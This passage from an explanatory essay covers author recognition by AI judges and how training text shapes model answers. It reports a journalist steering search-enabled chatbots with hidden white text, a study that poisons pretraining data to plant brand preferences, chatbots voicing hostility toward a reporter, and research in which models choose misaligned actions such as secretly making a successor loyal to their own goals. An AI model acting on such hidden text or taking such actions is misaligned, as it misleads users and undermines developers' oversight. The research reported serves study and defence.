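To separate the effect of the prose from that of the author's name, Moëll wrote five passages in the styles of the five novelists, with new characters and settings. Over the five replications, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. Moëll acknowledges that the imitations are worse writing, so a judge that had never heard of the novelists should also score them lower. Ratings from people who did not know the novels would have given some idea of how large a gap to expect from the writing alone.

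The scores for individual authors are mixed evidence for a recognition bonus. In the first run, the Baldwin imitation scored 8, the same as the original, which the model had not named. The imitations of García Márquez, Woolf and Ishiguro each scored two points below the originals, which it had named. A recognition bonus would produce this pattern, but the Morrison imitation scored 9, the same as the opening of *Beloved*, which the model had also named.

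In a second experiment, Moëll took the openings by Morrison, García Márquez and Woolf, added passages from *The Great Gatsby* and Orwell's *1984*, and rewrote each one six times. Five of the rewrites each weakened one feature, and the sixth weakened them all. DeepSeek R1 scored every version five times, and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored each version once.

| Change to the passage | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
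|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Neutral voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Moëll argues that a model relying only on its memory of a famous passage would have scored the damaged versions highly too. The large drops in score rule out a judge that gives a 9 to any passage with a trace of Morrison. They are weaker evidence that the model judged the prose alone, because the damage also makes a passage harder to recognise.

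Some rewrites of *Beloved* are easier to recognise than others. The original begins "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." The version with simpler vocabulary begins "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger." It keeps the house number and the shape of both sentences, so a model that knows the novel could still recognise it. The version with every change begins "The house was bad. It had bad feelings." Hardly anything in it points to Morrison. When its score falls, the cause could be that the prose is weaker, that the model no longer recognises the novel, or both.

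Recognition might also increase a drop in score. The model wrote that the neutral version of Woolf's passage "loses the intimate, psychological immediacy that defines the style". The word "loses" suggests that the model was comparing this version with the original. Part of the 5.7-point drop may therefore be a penalty for spoiling a well-known text, which an equally flat paragraph by an unknown writer would not receive.

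A better version of the experiment would make the same edits to strong prose by writers the model does not recognise, and record whether the model can still name the source of each edited famous passage. If simplifying the structure lowered the ratings of the unknown and famous texts by about the same amount, recognition would be unlikely to explain the drop.

### From remembered books to recognised writers

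In 2023, the known problem was that models remembered particular books. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) took short passages from 571 works of fiction, removed a character's name from each and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. The passages contained no other names, and a team member got none right when trying the task without looking anything up. GPT-4 was right for 98 percent of passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 percent from the first Harry Potter novel, but only about 2 percent from a group of novels by Black authors. For books published before 1928, GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with the number of Google results for phrases from the book.

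A model can also name the author of a text it has never seen, which memory of this kind cannot explain. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave an early public account of this in April 2026, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished column. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, a piece of fantasy fiction and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Piper used a private mode and got the same result for the column on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's API, so the model did not get her name from her account details.

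The model failed on passages by Piper's friends who had published little, although it sometimes wrongly guessed other members of the same online chat group. Its explanations for naming Piper were often nonsense. One writer testing her own work cannot show how common the ability is. A commenter on the article also suggested that the model might guess Piper because people know her for playing this game.

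### Which writers a model can name

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, answered that doubt in November with 18,677 texts by thousands of people. The models had to name each text's author from that text alone, without web access or a list of candidates. Gloire and Mitra had abandoned this open form of the task because their older models' answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse.

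The largest set was 15,136 referee reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never released the reviews or the referees' names, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. A team member who had been a programme chair of the conference ran this part alone to keep the reviews confidential.

| Model | ICML reviews with the author correctly named |
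|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

These figures accept an abbreviated first name or a missing middle name. With exact matching, Fable's score falls to 50.1 percent.

The team also collected writing that appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Fable named the writer of all 15 stories in this set by authors with more than a million ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and of 4 percent of the stories by authors with no Goodreads profile. It named at least one author of 46 percent of new language-processing papers, excluding those that a commercial detector labelled as AI-written. Papers are easier than stories in one respect, because naming any co-author counts as a success.

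Fame on Goodreads is a rough guide to how much of a writer's work was in a model's training data. Desai and colleagues found a better guide by giving the model only a name or username, having it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaging two ratings. Fable named none of the ICML reviewers it had rated 0, but correctly named the reviewer for 76 percent of reviews by people it had rated 3. Across all the texts, Opus 5.5 and Argon correctly named the writer for 1 to 4 percent of texts by people rated 0 and about 60 percent by people rated 3.

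The familiarity rating predicted identification better than outside measures did. In pairs of Reddit accounts where Opus identified only one, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating 89 percent of the time, whereas recent posting activity picked it out 78 percent of the time. For ICML reviewers, citation count correlated at only 0.11 with how often Fable recognised them, so academic eminence is not the same as familiarity to the model.

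This helps explain a result that seems to conflict with the new study. Gloire and Mitra found that a model narrowed down the author about as well when the target was a paper's least published author as when it was the most published. But their model chose from five names, and matching a topic to one of five research profiles takes far less knowledge of a person than producing the name unprompted.

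Some texts contain obvious clues to their author, such as self-citations. Fable named the author of 80 percent of public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17 percent of those that did not. Subject matter is another clue. For each of 34 papers, Opus 5.5 had to suggest two researchers who worked on the problem. Its suggestions included an author of 12 percent of the papers when it saw only five keywords and 53 percent when it saw the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus named an author of 76 percent. The tasks differed, so the increases do not measure exactly how much each extra part contributed. Still, removing the names may not anonymise a paper, because the title and abstract can point to an author and the judge needs to see them.

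### What rewriting hides

If a model recognises writers by their phrasing, rewording the text should hide their identity. Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite each text twice, making the style harder to identify while keeping the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name each writer from the rewritten versions.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
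| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | Both | 41% | 15–16% |
| Public peer reviews | Both | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting the texts removed more than half of the correct author identifications for the unpublished reviews but only a small share for stories and papers. A story keeps its plot, setting and characters when the sentences change, and a paper keeps its problem and method. Rewriting protected the best-known fiction writers least. Opus correctly attributed 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and still attributed 27.5 on average after the rewriting. The team did not test Fable, the strongest model, on rewritten texts.

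However, style alone can identify an author. Opus was given only a username and a forum name, and wrote comments in the style of that Reddit user. It then tried to name the user each comment imitated. Among users it had rated familiar and had identified from real comments, it named the right person from at least one of two imitations 45 percent of the time. The same model did the imitating and the guessing, so a different model might do worse. Even so, the result further weakens Moëll's pastiche test, because a model reading a good imitation of Morrison might respond to her reputation as well as her style.

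### Why deleting the name no longer makes a test blind

Suppose that a tester compares a judge's scores with and without the author's name. Knowing the author adds E points to the score, and the judge recognises the author in a share q of the runs without a name. If recognising an author has the same effect as reading the name, the unnamed runs already contain q × E points of reputation. The comparison then gives:

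Measured effect = (1 − q) × E

The test recovers the full effect when q is 0 and detects none of it when q is 1, however strongly the judge favours the author.

Fame tends to raise both q and E, which can reverse a tester's conclusions. Opus 5.5 named the writers of 92 percent of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, and 20 percent of stories by authors it rated as moderately familiar. Suppose that knowing the author is worth 2 points for the first group and 1 point for the second. The test would measure 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 points for the well-known authors and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points for the others. The less famous names would appear to have five times the effect of the famous ones, when their actual effect is half as large.

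The calculation may overstate the problem, because a model that can name an author on request may not identify the author when it is rating the prose. Desai and colleagues did not ask for quality scores, so their study cannot show whether recognition changes a judgement, and Moëll's evidence that it does is weak. But a tester can no longer assume that q is close to zero for a published writer.

A false byline creates a different problem, because it can conflict with the model's own recognition of the author. If a tester puts an unknown name on a story by Joyce Carol Oates, a model that recognises her writing may score the story as the unknown writer's or as hers. It may also treat the story as plagiarism or imitation and give it a lower score, which would look like a penalty for obscurity. A famous name on someone else's text can create the same conflict, because a model familiar with the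 famous writer's work may detect that the prose is unlike theirs.

Such conflicts may also have arisen in Haverals and Martin's experiment, since Queneau's *Exercises in Style* is well known. The label still had an effect of 34 points, but recognition may have weakened it, so the effect on an unfamiliar text could be larger.

### Keeping recognition out of a test

Rewriting a text to hide its author also changes the content that the judge is supposed to assess. This matters most in fiction, where the wording is much of the work. In Moëll's experiment, putting the passages into neutral prose lowered their scores by 2.3 points on average. A careful paraphrase can preserve a research paper's argument, but in the November study rewriting did little to hide who wrote the papers. It worked better for peer reviews, so it is a reasonable choice there if the tester checks that the criticisms keep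 their meaning.

Choosing writers whom the model does not know avoids most of the difficulty. Opus 5.5 could not name who wrote any of the 91 stories by writers it rated as unknown. Using an unpublished manuscript is not enough, because a model can still recognise a writer who has published a lot elsewhere, as Piper's drafts showed. However, a test with obscure writers cannot show how a judge treats a famous writer's real work, which may be what the user wants to know. The model may also mistake an unknown writer for a known one. ChatGPT attributed Piper's fantasy fiction to the established novelist K. J. Parker, and a wrong guess like this could give an unknown writer the benefit of someone else's reputation.

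A separate recognition check can catch both correct and mistaken guesses about the author. The tester opens a new conversation, gives the model the same text and asks who wrote it. Asking in the conversation that produces the rating would prompt the model to think about the author while judging the text. The check should also use the same reasoning effort as the rating, because more effort can help the model recall authors it knows less well. Fable's success rate with Reddit users it knew only slightly rose from 8 percent at the lowest effort to 38 percent at the highest.

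A model's stated confidence helps a tester interpret its guesses. When Fable gave a confidence of at least 25 percent for a recently published text, it was right 87 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less dependable, and about one in 20 of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80 percent or more. A model that gives no name may still have recognised the author, since models sometimes decline to guess for privacy reasons. For a large collection, a tester who knows the authors could instead give the model only their names and ask how familiar it is with each one. That is cheaper, but it gives only a probability that the model will recognise who wrote a given text. Opus and Argon failed to identify the writer for about 40 percent of the texts by people with the highest familiarity rating.

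The tester can use the results of the check to analyse recognised and unrecognised texts separately, with a label swap within each group. Comparing the two groups' average scores instead would repeat the problem with Moëll's 9.5 and 8, because the writers a model recognises most easily may also be better writers. If a famous name adds a point to unrecognised stories and nothing to recognised ones, what the model had learned about the recognised authors probably already affected their scores. However, a story that scores 9.5 without a name has little room to gain from any byline, whether or not the model has recognised its author.

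## Public figures and governments: how training text colours a model's answers

A language model learns a subject's reputation mainly from *training discourse*, the reviews, news, commentary and argument about that subject in the text it was trained on. People write a great deal about politicians, governments and well-known journalists, and much of it is partisan. Users also ask chatbots about these subjects without supplying any text to judge, so the answer depends on what the model learned in training and what it can look up.

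### What happened to Kevin Roose

On 16 February 2023, the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose published an article about a deeply unsettling conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had taken on a persona called Sydney (Willison, *Notes from Bing Chat*). The article spread widely. According to *AI Gossip* (2025), a philosophical analysis of chatbots that pass on damaging claims about people, friends and readers then sent Roose screenshots of chatbots that seemed unusually hostile to him, including some that ran on models with no connection to Bing. When asked questions such as "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?", they often began with ordinary facts about his career. One then produced several paragraphs about his alleged failings, accused him of manipulating Sydney with flattery and threats, and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

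Roose gave his own account in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024). The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* summarises his theory that developers had trained later models on his article and that these models had learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot.

The hostile answers were observed, but the explanation for them is a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that text about the episode entered the training data. The accusation about Sydney makes this plausible, though the model could also have found the story through a web search. The second is that this text made the answers more hostile. The screenshots are weak evidence for this, because people share a chatbot's rant more readily than a dull summary, and so they do not show how often hostile answers occurred. The question itself could also explain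 the hostility, since asking about a chatbot's feelings invites a dramatic reply and the training text contains plenty of fiction in which machines resent their critics. If so, the same question about other reporters who had criticised chatbots would produce similar answers.

### Training or live search

Roose then tried to improve the answers. On the advice of AI experts, he added flattering text to his personal website in white letters that human visitors would not see. The Decoder reports that within days, chatbots were praising him and leaving out the negative coverage unless asked. Roose said he could not be certain that his changes were the cause.

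Training is unlikely to explain such a fast change, because a developer has to collect new text, train a model on it and release the result. A chatbot that searches the web to answer a question can use a new page as soon as the search tool finds it. Roose's hidden text also included the deliberately absurd claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated the claim, though it called it humorous. Roose had invented the claim for his page, so its appearance in an answer is good evidence that the chatbot had used that page. It is weaker evidence that the page caused the praise, since a developer may have updated a chatbot in the same week.

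For anyone trying to correct a reputation, changing a web page can alter what a search tool finds but cannot remove what a model has already learned. The AI researcher Mark Riedl told Roose that once a model has memorised a piece of text from the internet, "it's memorialized in the language model".

The hidden text's success also does not show where the original hostility came from. A search for Roose's name in 2023 would have returned many articles about Sydney, so either live search or training text could have produced the hostile answers. Separating the two would require testing models with different training cut-offs, with search on and off.

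| | Training text ends before February 2023 | Training text ends later |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | The model cannot know about the article | Any knowledge of the article comes from training |
| Search on | Any knowledge of the article comes from search | It could come from either |

The two models in the top row isolate the effect of training, but they also differ in other ways. The newer one might be blunter about everybody. Asking both about a group of comparable reporters would correct for this:

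Effect of the coverage = (Roose's later score − Roose's earlier score) − (other reporters' later score − other reporters' earlier score)

Suppose the average tone of answers about Roose falls from 6 to 3 on a ten-point scale, while the average for other reporters falls from 6 to 5. The newer model's answers are then one point harsher on reporters in general, and the other two points of the fall are specific to Roose. The screenshots do not contain enough information for this calculation.

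### Nineteen models describe 3,991 political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) studied reputations on a much larger scale. They selected 3,991 politically relevant people, mostly politicians and military figures, each with a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations. They asked 19 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V2.5 and Russia's YandexGPT, about these people in whichever of the six languages each model supported. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

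The researchers wanted to avoid asking for opinions directly, because a model's answers to political questionnaires change with small differences in wording. They used two steps:

1. A model received a neutral request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden."
2. In a new conversation, the same model read its own description as the work of an unnamed writer and judged what that writer thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

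They also labelled the 3,991 people with 61 tags for political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag. The sets of averages differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were towards the conservative end.

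The clearest contrast was between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The people the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models described more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

### Conduct or commentary

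Suppose a model describes a general in harsh terms. It may have learned from court records that he ordered a massacre, or that newspapers usually describe him with words like "brutal". For most public figures in the survey, these explanations predict the same rating, because people who commit massacres also get bad press. Buyl and colleagues observed what the models wrote but did not vary the facts or the commentary in the training text, so they could not tell which explanation was correct.

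Comparing a model's answers across languages helps, because a person's conduct is the same whatever language the user writes in. If a model describes the same activist warmly in English and coldly in Chinese, her conduct alone cannot explain the difference. But the training text in each language may differ in which facts it includes about her, as well as in how favourable it is to her. The description could become less sympathetic because articles leave out her prison sentence or because they call it deserved.

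The developer's choices are another possible cause. The paper's title attributes the differences to the models' creators, who select the training text and train the models further on how to answer. If one model answers differently in two languages, that suggests the training text is the cause, although the further training may also work differently in each language. A difference between two models in the same language could come from either the text or the further training.

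In the second step of the method, each model rated its own description in the language of the prompt, which complicates the comparison. The phrase "convicted of subversion" might read as criticism in one language and as praise in another, so two descriptions with identical content could receive different ratings. Translating every description into one language and giving them all to the same raters would remove this problem.

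### Government text in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues combined six studies, five of them on China, to try to establish the cause. They began with the training text.

The team collected two sets of articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, which they call state-coordinated media. The first set has 530,694 newspaper articles that the researchers had traced to central government scripts, and the second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models.

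To compare two documents, the team counted how often each five-word sequence appeared in each and computed the *cosine similarity* of the counts. This measure is 0 when the documents share no sequences and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. For two documents of equal length with no repeated sequences, it equals the fraction of sequences they share. The team treated a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match, since web pages also contain advertisements and other material that would lower the score of a copied article.

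About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so removing those sites from a training set would leave most of this wording in place.

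Waight and colleagues report about 41 times as many matches with state-coordinated text as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio includes copies of state-coordinated wording on any site, but only Wikipedia's own pages. For a fairer comparison, they also searched for wording copied from Wikipedia, and state-coordinated text had 12 times as many matches.

Unlike CulturaX, the training text of commercial models is not public, so the team tested whether those models had memorised phrases from the state-coordinated articles. They took the thousand 20-word phrases most characteristic of the articles and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was close enough to the real ending. The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common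 phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

Guessing how a phrase ends is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers estimated that the state-coordinated phrases were, if anything, less predictable than the ordinary ones. The models had probably seen this wording in training, but the test does not show that it affected how they describe China.

### Training the same model on different news

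To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues changed the training text themselves. They started with Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights and very little Chinese in its original training. They trained separate copies further on one of three collections:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, date and length
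- ordinary Chinese web documents from CulturaX, excluding those that matched state-coordinated articles

All the copies and the original model then received the same English training in following instructions. The team asked each copy 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If it chose the copy's answer 50 percent of the time, that would mean the extra training had made no difference.

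After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer to almost 80 percent of the questions in Chinese. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. For example, the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on ordinary web documents both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The copy trained on the same number of unscripted state-controlled articles answered that China is not an autocracy but has a hybrid system.

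This experiment addresses the problem Buyl and colleagues could not solve. China's political system was the same for every copy of the model, so its conduct cannot explain why the answers differed. The comparison between scripted and unscripted articles is especially useful because both covered similar subjects in the same period. It is rather like a label swap on the training text, since the coverage changes while the events stay roughly constant. The match is imperfect because two articles on one topic can still report different facts.

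Like the side-by-side choices in Haverals and Martin's experiment, the 80 percent figure measures how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues' experiment may also exaggerate the effect of such articles in a real training set, because the copies of the model were trained on them last, and later training tends to affect a model more than earlier training. The team therefore describes the result as a plausible mechanism and does not claim to have reproduced commercial training.

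The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread to languages with a related writing system, particularly Japanese, and appeared more weakly in English. This pattern suggested a way to look for the effect in commercial models without seeing their training text.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If a model draws more on Chinese training text when asked a question in Chinese, state-coordinated media should make its answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They then translated one answer in each pair so that both were in the same language, sometimes Chinese and sometimes English. Nine research assistants, who could not see which answer was originally in Chinese, chose that answer as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time on average. For questions unrelated to China,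 the figure was 52.8 percent, which did not differ significantly from chance.

The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems:

| Model | Answers about China more favourable when prompted in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The judges might have had biases of their own, so three research assistants labelled a sample of the answers. Correcting the results with these labels made little difference. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. A general tendency to be more polite in Chinese would have affected those countries too.

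Models also answered real users' questions more favourably in Chinese. The team took 822 Chinese questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

None of these comparisons has a neutral baseline. English answers reflect English training text, which may be more critical of China than the facts justify, so a gap between the English and Chinese answers does not show which is more accurate. Ordinary Chinese writing may also be more favourable to China without any direction from the state. The Llama experiment supports this, since even ordinary Chinese web pages made the answers more favourable. The gap between languages in commercial models therefore probably reflects both state influence and Chinese writing in general.

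Besides language, developers' choices affect a model's answers. When the team compared DeepSeek R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99 percent of the prompts. Both models answered the same questions, so the difference must come from how each developer chose the training text or trained the model afterwards. The result fits the unusually large effect of the Chinese label on DeepSeek in Germani and Spitale's experiment.

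### Thirty-seven countries

China could be a special case, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Denmark. Domestic media probably supply much of the training text in these languages. The team asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, leaders and institutions, in both the national language and English.

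The models were more favourable in the national language in countries with less media freedom, as measured by the World Press Freedom Index. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language.

Unlike the Llama experiment, this is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth, in how much text they put online and probably in how well the models handle their languages. The researchers tested whether the models are generally warmer in certain languages by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear there, so a generally warmer tone cannot explain it. The results were also similar when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the language of comparison.

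National pride could still produce part of the pattern if people in less free countries sincerely write more warmly about their governments. Sincere support is hard to separate from state control, even in a survey of people, because censorship removes critics' writing as well as promoting the government's. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all of them. Their reading is reasonable, though the strength of the evidence varies. The Llama experiment shows that text from state-controlled media can change a model's answers, and the memorisation test shows that commercial models were probably trained on it. We don't know how much of the gap in commercial models' answers this text explains.

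The main results come from models released between 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues also repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the 37-country study with models that were current when the paper appeared, and published the results on a project page.

### Preferences between two companies

The Chinese articles mixed facts, claims and opinions. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used much simpler text, which makes the effect of a reputation easier to isolate. They trained small models from scratch and included short passages that favoured one of two competitors (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna), for example by claiming that one make of car was more comfortable. The products were the same in every run, so only the training text about them differed.

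The researchers then showed each model pairs of statements that were identical except that the company names were swapped. They recorded how often the model gave a higher probability to the statement that praised the favoured company. These statements had not appeared in training, so a model could not favour the company just by repeating a memorised passage. They ran the test before and after *instruction tuning*, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The instruction-tuning data contained no slanted passages.

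| Model and stage | No slanted text | 0.001% of training text | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights, before tuning | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million weights, after tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion weights, before tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights, after tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

In the larger model, making slanted text 0.001 percent of the training data raised the preference by 11 percentage points before tuning. Increasing the share from 0.01 to 0.1 percent made almost no difference. The amount of praise in the training text is therefore a poor guide to how strong the resulting preference will be. This may be one reason Khan and colleagues could not predict models' preferences among news outlets by counting documents.

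The larger model seems more sensitive to a tiny share of slanted text, but it also trained on about 20 times as much text, so the same share contained about 20 times as many slanted words. The experiment does not show whether model size or the number of slanted words caused the difference.

Instruction tuning removed most of the preference, especially in the larger model, where an increase of 19 points shrank to less than 3. The remaining shifts could partly be noise, since they are small and Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of companies. A user of the tuned model might never notice the slant. However, other experiments have found effects that lasted after tuning, so it would be risky to assume that tuning always works this well.

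### What models learn from writing about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied the reputation of AI systems, which applies to the model itself. Training text contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model told "You are an AI assistant" might use them to predict how such an assistant behaves, and then behave that way.

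The team trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. One used ordinary web text. Another used the same text after a filter removed most discussion of AI, which affected about 9 percent of the documents. The other two used ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving well in the other.

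The test contained 4,174 questions, each a choice between two actions. One action was *misaligned*, meaning it went against what the system's developers or users wanted, for example by secretly making a successor loyal to the system's own goals. The questions were in two groups, and the researchers had written artificial documents about the situations in the first group but not the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
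|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect on answers about both the situations they described and other situations. Those about badly behaved AI had a small effect on answers about the situations they described and no effect on the rest, so the evidence that the effect of negative portrayals extends to new situations is much weaker. However, the filtered model's lower rates of misaligned choices suggest that ordinary writing about AI had already made such choices more common.

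These effects lasted through later training better than the preferences between companies did. After the same instruction tuning, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version trained on bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary version, though it had chosen it more often before tuning. The effect of a reputation in the training text can therefore reverse during later training.

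The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one effect lasted and the other mostly faded. Tice and colleagues used larger models, at least ten times the share of added text, and millions of varied documents instead of a few dozen short passages. Their tuning data also contained little about the situations in the test, so tuning was less likely to replace what the models had learned.

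Before tuning, the documents had the largest effects when the team added them near the end of training. This supports Waight and colleagues' concern that their Llama experiment, where the news articles came last, might overstate the influence the same articles would have if they were scattered through a normal training run.

Training each version took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so the team could train only one model for each condition. Part of the difference between two versions may therefore be due to chance in training. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 45 to 9 percent, but it could explain much of the rise from 45 to 51 percent.

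### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Training several versions of a model shows whether a type of text has an effect, but not which documents are behind a particular answer. *Training-data attribution* tries to identify those documents, and its two main approaches measure different things.

An *exact-match search* looks for passages from a model's answer in its training text. Software first indexes the text so that it can quickly find any sequence of words among billions of documents. The user then looks up the longest sequences that the answer shares with the training text. If a chatbot claimed that a politician "was forced to resign over the bridge contract", the search might find those words in an old newspaper article.

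A match between an answer and a training document shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of places, and a model can produce an ordinary sentence that was not in its training text. A failed search is also inconclusive, because a hostile answer about a politician can come from hundreds of articles that criticise him in different words, none of which the answer repeats.

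An *influence function* estimates how the answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. It works in three steps:

1. Calculate how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the probability of the answer. This list of numbers is the answer's *gradient*, g(a).
2. Calculate the same list for the training document, g(z). It shows which changes to the weights would make the document more probable, and therefore how training on the document pushes them.
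3. Combine the two lists, allowing for how strongly the rest of the training text holds each weight, or combination of weights, in place. A large table of numbers called the *Hessian*, H, measures this resistance.

The result is:

Influence of document z on answer a ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The raised T means the formula multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, so a weight counts for less if the other documents strongly constrain it. A document with positive influence made the answer more likely, and one with negative influence made it less likely.

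Suppose a model has a single weight, the answer's gradient is 0.6, the document's gradient is 0.5 and the resistance is 3. The influence is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.1. If the document is one of 1,000 that count equally, removing it should lower the logarithm of the answer's probability by 0.1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001. The probability itself would fall by about 0.01 percent of its value, which is too small to notice.

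This is a serious limitation for studying reputations, which usually come from many similar documents. If 300 of the 1,000 documents had the same influence, adding up the estimates would predict a fall of about 3 percent. But the formula is accurate only for small changes, and removing almost a third of the training text is a large one. The estimate also assumes that training has settled into a stable state. For a model with billions of weights, the full Hessian is too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

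Measuring an article's influence on tone requires one further adjustment, because an article that merely mentions Kevin Roose may make every answer about him more probable, including friendly ones. Subtracting the article's influence on a neutral answer from its influence on a hostile answer removes this shared effect. Roose's theory would gain support if the largest differences came from coverage of Sydney, and would look much weaker if they came from science fiction about vengeful computers.

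Even then, the result would be a prediction of how the model would answer without those documents. Confirming it means retraining the model without them and asking the same question. The models that Tice and colleagues released would be useful for checking attribution methods, because the researchers know how the training texts differ. A good method should identify the documents about well-behaved AI as a major reason for the aligned choices of the model trained on them.

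### Why outsiders cannot trace a closed model

An exact-match search requires the training text, and an influence function requires both the text and the weights. The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish neither. Some developers release the weights but keep the text private. Researchers can train these models further, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2, but they can't find out which of the original documents shaped an answer.

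| Method | What it requires | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase completion | Access to the model's answers | The model has probably seen a particular text |
| Comparing languages or training cut-offs | Access to the model's answers | The answers differ in the way that a theory predicts |
| Exact-match search | The training text | Where the wording of an answer occurs |
| Influence function | The training text and the weights | Which documents probably made an answer more or less likely |
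| Training with and without certain documents | Control over the training | Whether those documents change the answers |

A user of a closed model can use only the first two rows. Searching a public collection such as CulturaX can suggest what the company's collection contains, since both probably draw on the same public websites, but the company may have filtered out the relevant pages or bought other text. Asking the model where it got its opinion is no substitute, because a model has no record of what it learned from which document and may name a plausible source that had no influence.

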